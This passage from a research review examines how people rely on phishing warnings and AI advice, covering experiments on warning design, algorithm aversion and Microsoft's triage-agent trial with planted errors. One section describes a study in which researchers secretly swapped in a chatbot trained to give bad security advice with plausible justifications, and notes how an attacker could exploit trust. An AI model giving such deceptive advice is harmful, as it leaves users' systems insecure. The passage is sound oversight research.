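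Habituation is therefore well established, but it doesn't explain everything, as the survey by Reeder and colleagues suggests. Changing a warning's appearance could also have a drawback that these experiments weren't designed to detect. People who expect warnings to look different each time may find it harder to tell a genuine one from a fake. Browsers and email programs had not adopted polymorphic warnings, according to Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?*

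In an earlier study from 2014, Vance, Anderson, Kirwan and David Eargle compared what people say about security with what they do. Students used their own laptops to sort pictures of Batman on the web into drawings and photographs, and malware warnings appeared as they worked. A student who ignored enough of the warnings saw a laughing skull, a ten-second countdown and a message telling them to say goodbye to their computer. It was only a picture, but some students were alarmed enough to rush out and report it.

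The students' earlier answers about how they viewed security risks didn't predict who would ignore the warnings until the staged hack had put security on everyone's mind. Electrical brain responses to gains and losses in a separate gambling task predicted behaviour both before and after the hack. The finding supports measuring behaviour directly, since people's stated concern about security seems to guide them only when they are thinking about it. It is weaker evidence about the value of a scare, because the researchers measured behaviour only shortly afterwards.

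### Where the warning appears

A banner above a suspicious email leaves the reader to work out what is wrong. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested whether a warning works better beside the suspicious link. They recruited 701 people online, told them the study was about dead links, and asked them to check whether the links in ten emails worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link.

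The link warnings showed the address where the link actually led. Some were always visible, and others appeared when the participant moved the mouse over the link. Half of the warnings also used "forced attention", which disabled the link in the email so that participants had to click the address inside the warning to continue.

| Warning | Click-through on phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
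| Banner above the email | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, appears on hover | 30.4% |
| Beside the link, always visible, forced attention | 15.6% |
| Full browser page after the click | 11.8% |
| Beside the link, appears on hover, forced attention | 8.7% |

Forced attention made a large difference, but whether the warning was permanent or appeared on hover had no significant effect. Participants clicked about as many harmless links in every group, so the warnings didn't deter them from clicking links in general. The full-page browser warning also did well, but Petelka and colleagues suspected that their task had helped it. Participants only had to report whether a link worked, so they could stop at the warning, whereas someone trying to pay a bill might have a reason to continue.

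Participants spent less time hovering over phishing links as they saw more warnings, which could be a sign of habituation. But those who saw the link warnings also clicked on fewer phishing links as the study went on. They may have learned to recognise the warning and obey it without examining the address. Paying less attention to a warning therefore does not always mean complying with it less. Over ten emails, it can mean that people have started to rely on the tool instead of judging the links themselves.

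### Delaying the click

Disabling the link for a few seconds is another way to interrupt a habit. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues compared this with forced attention in an experiment with 1,320 people. The task was similar, with 15 emails, three of them phishing. Groups waited 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds, with or without forced attention, and a control group saw no warning.

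The control group clicked on 87.5 percent of the phishing links, compared with an average of 43.9 percent for the groups that saw a warning. Among the warned groups, the rate was 38.5 percent with forced attention and 49.2 percent without it. A delay of any length reduced the rate from 50.5 to 42.2 percent, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between two seconds and five. Groups with both forced attention and a delay averaged 37.5 percent, only one percentage point below the average for all groups with forced attention.

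A delay made people look for longer. They hovered over each phishing link for about 2.1 seconds with a delay and 1.8 seconds without one. Some participants welcomed the pause, and others wanted it removed. Two wrongly thought that the software was checking the link during the countdown and that the link was safe once it became clickable.

The click-through rates were far higher than those for the best warnings of 2019. One possible reason is that the earlier warning was headed "Fake Website, Don't Click!" and the later one "This link might be dangerous!" Another is that people felt safe, as 59 percent said they had clicked because they were in a research study. Clicking on a phishing link also led to the real company's website, and 131 participants mentioned that this had lowered their trust in the warnings or led them to click through later ones. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment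 are much more reliable than any single percentage, since all the participants faced the same artificial conditions.

### Warnings that explain themselves

A warning can also explain why an email is suspicious. Writing these explanations by hand takes time, so Cau and colleagues tested whether language models could write them. They compared five groups of 150 people. One group read explanations by human experts, and the other four read explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B, two models released in 2024, each writing in two styles. A feature-based explanation identifies the suspicious detail, such as a link whose address is a bare string of numbers. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have made the email look safe.

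Participants believed they were trying out a new email program. They went through 14 emails, two of which were phishing, and a warning appeared if they clicked on a phishing link. Click-through on phishing ranged from 7.5 percent with Claude's feature-based explanations to 14.6 percent with Llama's, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two groups.

The researchers did not find a difference between the models' explanations and the experts', but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the models' explanations were at least as effective. The experts' group also came from an earlier study with the same procedure, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between it and the other four groups. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explaining a warning is better than not explaining it.

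Participants rated Llama's warnings as significantly easier to understand than the experts', but here too they didn't click through them less. Clicking was more strongly associated with how participants interpreted the warning. Those who read it as an instruction not to continue had 78 percent lower odds of clicking through. Participants who were more familiar with such warnings had higher odds, which would fit habituation. Both results are correlations, and a cautious person may be more inclined to read any warning as an instruction to stop.

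*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh, 2025) compared warnings that included explanations with plain ones. Its system, PhishXplain, runs after a browser has flagged a website. A small language model on the user's computer searches the page's code for up to four suspicious features, and the warning marks them on a picture of the page. In a month-long test, the system produced explanations for about 94 percent of 7,091 flagged phishing sites. In a sample the researchers checked, about 96 percent of the features it named were correct.

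In the user study, 75 people saw four warnings with explanations, and another 75 saw the standard Google warning for the same four sites. Everyone then judged screenshots of eight new websites without any warnings. The group that had seen explanations classified 87 percent of the phishing sites correctly, compared with 60 percent for the other group. It also classified more of the harmless sites correctly, 74 percent compared with 65 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who knew little about security gained the most.

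The study is mainly evidence about teaching. Saha Roy and colleagues chose test sites with the same kinds of features that the explanations had just pointed out, and tested people within minutes. They didn't measure click-through, so the user study doesn't show whether explained warnings stop more people from going on to a dangerous site. Pham and colleagues report that Lain and colleagues, in a much larger workplace experiment with more than 14,000 participants, found that detailed warnings did not protect people significantly better than short ones. Both results could be true, because an explanation may teach people who have been asked to study it but do little for employees trying to get through their mail.

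### When the warning is wrong

An explanation should also help people notice when a warning is wrong, but there is little evidence on whether explanations do this. The 2019 experiment on placement included no false alarms, and PhishXplain's users saw only correct warnings. Cau and colleagues included one false alarm, as did Petelka and colleagues in the experiment on delays. A warning that improved people's judgement would produce a low click-through rate on phishing links and a high one on harmless links.

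| Type of warning | Experiment | Click-through on phishing | Click-through on the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced attention | Petelka and colleagues | 38.5% | 32.8% |
| Link delay | Petelka and colleagues | 42.2% | 41.4% |
| Feature-based explanation by a model | Cau and colleagues | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual explanation by a model | Cau and colleagues | 12.0% | 10.0% |

These warnings changed how often people clicked, but in every row people obeyed the wrong warnings about as often as the right ones. The comparison is imperfect because, in the experiment on delays, the false alarm nearly always came last, after three correct warnings had given participants good reason to believe it. Participants in both studies also lost nothing by leaving a harmless link alone, while an employee who ignores a genuine invoice may have to explain why.

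Cau and colleagues are inconsistent about which click-through rate is better for the false alarm. In their methods, they say that a higher rate is preferable because it shows that people recognised the system's mistake. Yet they later present the lower rate for counterfactual explanations as an advantage, though it is a disadvantage by their first standard. The difference between the explanation styles was not significant.

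Their choice of models raises a more serious problem. They tested 13 language models before the experiment and rejected two partly or wholly because they couldn't get them to write an explanation for the false alarm. That made sense for the experiment, which needed a text for every warning, but in a real product, a model that doesn't produce a convincing reason to fear a harmless email might be the better one. A system that can justify any verdict will also make false alarms more persuasive, and explanations written for security analysts carry the same risk.

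Most of these studies measure under-reliance on correct warnings. That was a sensible priority for browser makers, whose malware and phishing warnings are mostly correct, and the measurements are good because they record what people did. The studies provide less evidence about over-reliance, and almost none about whether people take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. In the email experiments, every phishing link triggered a warning for participants assigned to receive warnings. The unaided test of PhishXplain came closer to measuring this, but the tool was absent altogether, so participants could not infer anything from the lack of a warning.

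A modest change to the email experiments would fill this gap. Researchers could flag several phishing emails correctly, leave one unflagged, and compare how often people with and without the warning tool click the link in the unflagged email. If people with the tool click more often, the warnings have made them less careful about phishing emails the tool misses.

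## Experiments on advice from AI given to lay users and students

People seldom think about who wrote a browser warning, but they usually know that a chatbot's answer or an algorithm's recommendation came from a machine, and they may value it more or less for that reason. Some researchers have tested this by giving people the same advice with different source labels. Others vary how often the advice is wrong, which tests more directly whether people catch errors. Most participants were students or members of the public, so the findings apply only indirectly to working analysts, who have taken part in separate trials.

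### The same recommendation from a person or an algorithm

In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues gave 57 master's students in computer science eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each describing a software flaw, and asked them to judge how likely attackers were to exploit it. The students had attended three hours of lectures and practised with the centre's scoring table, which awards points for factors such as the existence of working attack code.

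Every report came with a recommendation of "medium" or "high". Half of each student's recommendations supposedly came from A. Milliband, a senior analyst with over 15 years of experience, and half from HackHunter, an established machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. The researchers altered half of the recommendations so that they contradicted the centre's rating.

The students disagreed more often with HackHunter. The AI label multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 1.9 (regression coefficient 0.65, p = 0.001). Altering the recommendation multiplied the odds by only about 1.4, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). So the adviser's name had a clearer effect on the students than whether the advice was right. However, the altered recommendations were only one level off, so some of the errors may have been hard to spot.

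Extra scepticism about AI helps a reviewer only if it leads them to reject mainly wrong recommendations. The main regression treats source and error as separate influences, so it can't show whether this happened. Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing with a recommendation compared with those without it, and van Gerwen and colleagues found no sign that they were better at identifying the altered recommendations. Knowledge of machine learning made no detectable difference.

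The students rated the two advisers as equally biased, and saw bias mainly when they disagreed with a recommendation. A questionnaire about bias would therefore not have shown that they treated the two advisers differently.

A pilot study described in Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* had a similar result. Participants read short dilemmas, such as whether to approve a software update, each with one safe and one unsafe piece of advice. They trusted the same advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI system rather than a cybersecurity adviser. The university's announcement gives no sample size or figures, so the study is only weak additional evidence.

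A label may affect how people treat advice even if it doesn't name a human expert. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Whyte in which military professionals and workshop participants faced a cyber conflict scenario. Participants were wary of intelligence from an algorithm unless they believed people were in the loop, even though the information was the same in both cases.

### Over-reliance in a game with money

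Outside security, by contrast, *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often to their own detriment and that of others.

The team's earlier design paper, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck and colleagues, 2023), describes the kind of game used. One player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the sum triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. The first player sees how the partner behaved in earlier rounds and, in one round, gets a single piece of advice labelled as coming from an expert or an AI. The player has had no chance to learn whether the adviser is any good.

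The decision threshold for this game is easy to work out. If the sum is S, a fair partner returns 1.5S, so handing it over pays on average when

1.5qS > S, or q > 2/3

where q is the chance that the partner is fair. Suppose a partner has shared in nine of ten rounds, and the player takes q to be 0.9. Handing the money over is then worth 1.35S. A player who accepts advice to keep it gives up 0.35S on average, and a partner who would have shared loses 1.5S. The bad advice costs the partner more than the person who took it.

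Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, tried a simplified version of the game with 71 people and found no difference between advice labelled as ChatGPT's and advice labelled as another participant's. Time pressure made no difference either. This is a bachelor's thesis with fewer participants than the 104 its own calculation required, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the effect may depend on details of the game.

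### Why the results conflict

The security experiments found a preference for human advice, which researchers call "algorithm aversion". The money game found the opposite preference, called "algorithm appreciation".

The difference in stakes does not seem to explain why the two experiments had different results. The money game had real stakes, whereas the master's students received a small course bonus for taking part. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. By that pattern, the paid experiment should have found more aversion than the student experiment, but it found less.

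Other evidence suggests that stakes reduce reliance on AI advice without eliminating it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which some participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without access and got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy led them to seek less advice and answer better, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without access. Imagined stakes seem to protect people even less. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulation of drone strikes in which participants' first choices were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final choices, made after unreliable advice from a robot, were right only about 50 percent of the time. This happened even though the researchers had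 shown them pictures of innocent civilians and of the devastation from a drone strike, and had urged them to treat the task as real.

The studies also differ in that the Utrecht pilot reports trust, while the money game recorded choices. According to *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither kind of advice changed what people did when money depended on it, whichever kind they preferred. A gap between opinion and behaviour could therefore explain the Utrecht result, but it doesn't explain why the master's students disagreed with HackHunter, because their disagreement was itself behaviour.

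The task is a more likely explanation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore, in which lay people were more receptive to estimates and forecasts if they thought an algorithm had made them. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Predicting a stranger's next move from a record of past moves is a forecast. The master's students had a report to read and a scoring table they had practised with, so they could form their own judgement and compare it with the advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because players in the money game also had their own judgement and overrode it.

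People's beliefs about how good humans and AI are at a task probably matter more than their general attitude to AI. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave over 1,100 online workers suggestions from an AI or from other people. Whether participants heeded a suggestion depended on how well they thought humans and AI performed that task. Once they heeded it, they used it in much the same way whatever its source. On this account, labelling advice as human or AI affects whether people consider it at all, and either label can make them more or less likely to do so. An analyst with 15 years of experience sounds like a good judge of software flaws, but it is less obvious what would make someone an expert in a money game with strangers.

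The wording of the label can have a similar effect. Schreck and colleagues cite work by Hou and Jung in which changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm produced opposite results. In an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance varied with people's knowledge of AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

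Exposure to errors might also contribute. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes earlier findings that people lose confidence in an AI system faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes. The master's students received four recommendations from HackHunter, two of them wrong, while players in the money game saw only one piece of advice. But nobody told the students which recommendations were wrong, and they didn't reliably notice.

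The adviser's perceived competence at the particular task is the explanation that best fits these results, but none of the experiments tests it against all the others. A direct test would give all participants the same security reports, pay some participants for accuracy, and vary how competent each adviser sounded.

Labels are also only part of what makes AI advice persuasive. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, let people talk to a chatbot while choosing between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly worse. The chatbot increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and reduced them by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were significantly less effective. Unlike a fixed recommendation with a changed label, a chatbot can respond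 to each doubt as it comes up.

### Described and experienced reliability

People can learn how often a tool is wrong by reading its accuracy rate (description) or by using it and seeing the results (experience). In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues planned to compare the two for phishing warnings by measuring how much participants trusted the warnings, whether they obeyed them and how good their decisions were. A related design by Chen, Proctor and Li (2016), in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, also varied how difficult the emails were and whether the tool tended towards false alarms or misses. Both are conference abstracts that present a method without results, but their distinction between description and experience is important for any tool with an advertised accuracy rate.

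A user's experience of a tool may differ from its description partly because the user sees too few warnings to encounter an error. If a tool's warnings are right 90 percent of the time, a user who sees ten of them has about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the power of ten) of seeing no errors. To that user the tool would appear perfect, even though one warning in ten is wrong. If the warnings are right only 75 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 6 percent. Users also need feedback to learn from experience, and someone who obeys a false alarm and deletes the email may never find out that it was harmless.

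*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment outside security in which people read game show transcripts and decided who was lying, with advice from an AI. With a low-quality adviser, they did worse than they could have unaided, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered when the researchers disclosed how accurate the AI was. A high-quality adviser helped them with or without disclosure.

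The benefit of stating a model's accuracy may shrink as people gain experience with it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected trust, but much less once people had seen how accurate the model was in practice. Relying more on experience makes sense if the model stays the same. If an attacker tampers with it, both the stated accuracy and the user's good experience are out of date.

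### A chatbot that turned bad

Lit and colleagues tested what happens in that case. They told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they were trying out a new chatbot for setting up a work-from-home laptop. Participants completed five tasks on a virtual Windows computer and could not look anything up online. For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a language model that mostly gave sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, often with a plausible justification. The order of the tasks varied, so about six people did each task with the bad version.

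After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were. The researchers classified each rating as trust or distrust, using participants' comments and actions to decide the middle scores.

| Topic | Bad advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two network ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
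| Antivirus | Run more than one program at the same time | 4 | 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. The paper also reports that 16 of 30 tasks were completed with bad advice, which conflicts with those counts, because eight people following two pieces and four following one would make 20. The researchers lost the computer logs of three participants. By either count, people followed the bad advice more than half the time.

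Participants distrusted the bad version in 17 of the 28 cases in the table, compared with 8 of 42 for the good version. Some followed the bad version's advice anyway. One had little confidence in the firewall instructions but, having no experience with firewalls, carried them out. Another opened the ports and later wrote that they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely. Nobody reported suspecting that the researchers had swapped the chatbot.

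Participants also tended to trust the chatbot more when it told them correctly where to find a setting, and less when its directions didn't match the screen. One participant thought the chatbot's advice to disable the screen lock was bad but still rated the chatbot higher than on the previous task, apparently because the directions to the menu were accurate. People could check the directions immediately but had no quick way to check the security advice. An attacker who altered the security advice but left the directions accurate could therefore benefit from the trust the directions earned.

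The experiment's set-up encouraged participants to follow the chatbot's advice. Participants were instructed to base their work on that advice, and in the scenario their new employer had supplied the chatbot. They were paid the same whatever they did, and the laptop held none of their own data. Some of their behaviour is also hard to call over-reliance, because someone who knew nothing about network ports and had no internet access could hardly have discovered the error. Choosing a very short password is a clearer case of over-reliance.

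### Why familiar topics protected people

Participants were most suspicious of the advice on screen locks and encryption. They could question it without technical knowledge because it conflicted with a danger they already understood, such as a stranger sitting down at an unlocked laptop.

The advice to run a second antivirus program seemed sensible because the second might catch what the first misses, and one participant called this a smart move. Recognising that the two programs shouldn't run at the same time takes more specific knowledge, which one of the people who distrusted the advice already had. Few participants knew enough about ports to have an opinion on the firewall advice.

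Passwords were the exception. Although the topic is familiar, most people who received the bad advice made a weak password, such as one built from the names of a person and a pet. The model had been trained to justify its advice by claiming that long passwords were outdated. Lit and colleagues suggest that participants may have accepted this as one more set of rules because they were used to different websites having different ones. Familiarity seems to have helped much more when people knew why a precaution mattered than when they knew it only as a rule that might have changed. The study had only about six people per topic, so this is more a plausible reading of the interviews and logs than a measured effect.

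The supposedly good chatbot also made errors. It told some participants that a 30-minute screen-lock delay was acceptable, and others that they could keep two antivirus programs if they used one only for manual scans. Nobody who received the antivirus advice questioned it. A user who learns to watch for sabotage may still miss ordinary mistakes like these.

### Language models as aids to non-experts

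The sabotaged chatbot shows that bad advice can do harm, but a tool that is usually right may still help more than it hurts. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*. In the first, 34 people sorted emails into phishing and legitimate, with help from Llama 2 7B on some of the emails. In the second, 24 people with a computer science background, none of them professional analysts, looked for intrusions in network traffic with help from GPT-4.

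The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged items that really were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious items that participants flagged.

| Task | Measure | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Phishing | Recall | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 59% | 50% | 75% |

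On the intrusion task, people using the model caught a larger share of attacks than people or the model did alone. This is encouraging for human review because it suggests that people and the model don't always miss the same attacks. But participants always did the intrusion task unaided first, so some of the gain may come from practice. Each person also judged only six emails or four traffic samples, and the small improvements on phishing could easily be due to chance. Both models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, which probably make fewer errors but may also be more convincing when they are wrong.

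Tariq and colleagues also counted how people responded when the model disagreed with their first answer.

| Response | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for the model's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one (over-reliance) | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer against the model's right one (under-reliance) | 8 | 6 |

Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones, partly because the model was rarely wrong. On the intrusion task, about 13 percent of its answers in 48 sessions were wrong, or roughly six, so five cases of over-reliance is a lot. The counts leave out people who kept a right answer against wrong advice, so they can't show exactly how often people caught the model's errors. They are still a reason not to judge reviewers by the tool's overall benefit.

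Participants in the phishing task were more likely to follow advice that was worded confidently. The coefficient for a definite verdict was 1.57 (p = 0.026), so the odds of following it were nearly five times as high as for a hesitant one. This sometimes led to mistakes, because participants also accepted confident answers that were wrong and sometimes ignored cautious answers that were right.

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) compared 11 master's students who did a set of security tasks unaided with 10 others who could use any language model. The largest reported difference was on a harmless email, which 18 percent of the unaided group and 88 percent of the aided group classified correctly. But the paper elsewhere gives 64 percent as the unaided group's lowest score, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The groups were also convenience samples whose average ages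 differed by more than four years, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models.

The researchers also conclude that less resilient people, meaning those who recover less easily from stress, are more prone to automation bias when they use a model. The data support this only weakly, because the ten aided students hardly differed in resilience, which left little variation to relate to their behaviour. Their average resilience score was 17.9 on a scale from 6 to 30, with a standard deviation of only 0.88.

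The aided students' answers were more alike than those of the unaided students. When Pekaric and colleagues asked which threat each of four defences suited best, every aided student matched redundancy (keeping spare copies and systems) with ransomware. Only 54.5 percent of the unaided students did, and the rest chose a range of other threats. Such agreement is welcome when the model is right, but it weakens the protection that a second reviewer normally provides. Two people who independently miss 20 percent of phishing emails will both miss the same email only 4 percent of the time, but that rises to 20 percent if both accept the verdicts of a model that misses 20 percent.

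## Experiments with security analysts using AI tools

Trials with working security staff are rarer than experiments with students, and most measure how much a tool helps when it is right. In a 2025 trial of its phishing triage agent, Microsoft also gave professional analysts some deliberately wrong verdicts. The results are fairly direct evidence of whether human reviewers catch an AI defender's errors, but they are easy to misread.

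### The Copilot trials

Microsoft's earlier trials tested Copilot for Security, an assistant built into its security software that summarises incidents, explains scripts and suggests responses. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants investigated two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one run from a hijacked mailbox. Half, chosen at random, could use Copilot. The researchers tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 security professionals over the following winter.

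| Measure | Group | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score (out of 15) | Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Multiple-choice score (out of 15) | Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in a written summary (out of 15) | Novices | 5.89 | 10.61 |
| Key facts in a written summary (out of 15) | Professionals | 4.67 | 6.95 |

Professionals were 7 percent more accurate with Copilot, and nearly all of that gain came from the questions about scripts. They were also about 23 percent faster after an adjustment for accuracy. They were slower on the shortest task, possibly because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

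Novices with Copilot scored almost as well as professionals with it, and their summaries contained more of the key facts. But participants could paste Copilot's summary into their answer. The language model that marked the summaries counted facts without checking for unsupported claims, so an invented detail in a pasted summary would have lost no content marks. The trial therefore can't show whether the novices understood the incident or copied a good answer.

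The novices with Copilot also misjudged how much time it had saved them. They estimated 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only five minutes longer, partly because many in that group gave up.

Microsoft ran similar trials with administrators. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested Copilot on tasks such as troubleshooting sign-ins. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested 162 administrators' use of an agent that helps manage access rules.

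The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a not-for-profit organisation, tested Dropzone AI's product with the company's support. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security work to investigate two alerts with or without the product. Those who used it finished 45 percent faster on one alert and 61 percent faster on the other. The press release also gives accuracy gains of 22 and 29 percent, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores that don't match these gains. Its scores are 97 percent with the product and 86 percent without it on the first alert, and 85 and 81 percent on the second, which are relative gains of about 13 and 5 percent.

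Both groups were equally confident in their findings, which Virtualization Review presents as evidence against over-reliance. This evidence is weak because an analyst who has accepted a wrong answer may feel as confident as one who has worked out the right one. The study also used only escalated alerts, where the analyst's job was to validate a malicious finding, so it could not show whether analysts notice attacks that a tool has labeled harmless.

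### How Microsoft planted errors

For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or non-malicious, using screenshots, the message text, lists of links and safe copies of attachments. They could not go back and change an answer.

The emails were a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors for the analysts to catch. To turn a phishing email into a false negative, Bono changed the agent's verdict to non-malicious and replaced its reasons with generic ones that suited the email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the reasons the agent had given for a harmless email from Microsoft 365. The trial used ten false negatives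 and five false positives, and Bono made sure that no detail in the new reasons obviously contradicted the email.

Every analyst's queue had the same make-up:

| | Email is phishing | Email is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's verdict is "malicious" | 4 | 1 (planted error) |
| Agent's verdict is "non-malicious" | 1 (planted error) | 19 |

Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and knew nothing of any AI. The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open a file with its reasons. Their queue began with the five emails that the agent had labeled malicious. The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

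Bono also told the Aware group that about 80 percent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 percent of its non-malicious verdicts were correct. These were the exact rates in their queue (4 out of 5, and 19 out of 20).

Analysts earned four points for a correct answer on a phishing email and one point for a correct answer on a harmless email, because missing an attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. Those who made an honest effort received $35 to $85, depending on how they ranked on speed and accuracy combined.

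### Productivity and accuracy

In the main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that analysts review only the emails the agent flags as malicious, as they do in the real product. No one in the trial worked that way, so Bono calculated the figure from the Aware group's performance on the flagged part of the queue.

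Bono attributes 83 percent of the measured gain to the shorter queue and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. About 12 percent of the sampled emails were malicious, so if a perfect agent hid all the harmless ones, an analyst would find about 8.5 times as many malicious emails per minute even if she worked no faster or more accurately. With a less accurate agent and more phishing in the queue, the gain falls from a factor of 6.5 to 3.1.

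This measure of productivity also doesn't account for attacks that the agent misses, because the formula for the assisted analysts includes the agent's precision but not its recall, the share of attacks that it flags. An agent that wrongly closed half of all phishing emails could get the same score as one that closed none.

Bono reports accuracy separately, for a perfect agent and for one with 80 percent precision and recall. The F1 score combines the two measures.

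| | Control group | With a perfect agent | With an 80 percent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The claimed 77 percent improvement in accuracy is the rise in F1 score when analysts worked with a perfect agent. Precision had to be perfect in that case because analysts saw only phishing emails, so they could not raise a false alarm.

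Analysts both removed and introduced errors when they reviewed the emails that the 80 percent agent had flagged as malicious. On its own, the agent has a precision and a recall of 0.80. Review raised precision to 0.88 because the analysts rejected some of the false positives, but it lowered recall to 0.70 because they also rejected 12 percent of the real attacks the agent had caught.

Bono concludes that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection, because recall did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the assisted analysts and the control group. But the estimate, adjusted for experience, was a drop of four percentage points, and a trial of this size can't rule out a real loss. One of the trial's stated questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either way, and the estimated drop is just outside that.

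Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall eight or nine points higher than the others when identifying phishing emails. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts do more of this work day to day.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

Analysts in the Aware group judged the whole queue, including the emails the agent had called harmless, so Bono could count how often they were wrong about each type of email. The control group judged the same types without seeing the agent's verdicts, so its answers are an independent review.

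| Email and agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correctly called malicious | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Phishing, wrongly called harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The last row is the most important. Of the analysts who saw the agent's wrong benign verdict, 46 percent (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17 percent (about 9 of 52) of those who saw no verdict. Each analyst had one such email. The 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

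The two groups did not differ significantly on emails that the agent wrongly called malicious. Bono takes this as a sign that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts. But the data are also compatible with a fairly large effect, since the uncertainty around the six-point difference runs from about −13 to +24 points. The emails were also hard to judge, as nearly half of the control group called them malicious without AI advice. The result depends on only five emails.

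Bono's other evidence against rubber-stamping is that the Aware group spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the control group. But the Aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start of the queue, while the control group saw them throughout. Part of the extra time could be because the Aware group was still getting used to the task.

The table of times also has an error. It lists the Aware group's time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 for non-malicious ones and 50.5 for the full set, but an overall average can't be larger than the averages of both its parts. The numbers make sense if the first two are minutes per email and the third is minutes for the whole queue. Five emails at 2.8 minutes and twenty at 1.8 come to 50 minutes, and the control group's figures of 1.9, 2.4 and 56.9 fit the same reading. If that is right, the Aware group still spent an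 average of nearly two minutes on each non-malicious email, which is too slow for people clicking through without looking.

### Whether the deference was a mistake

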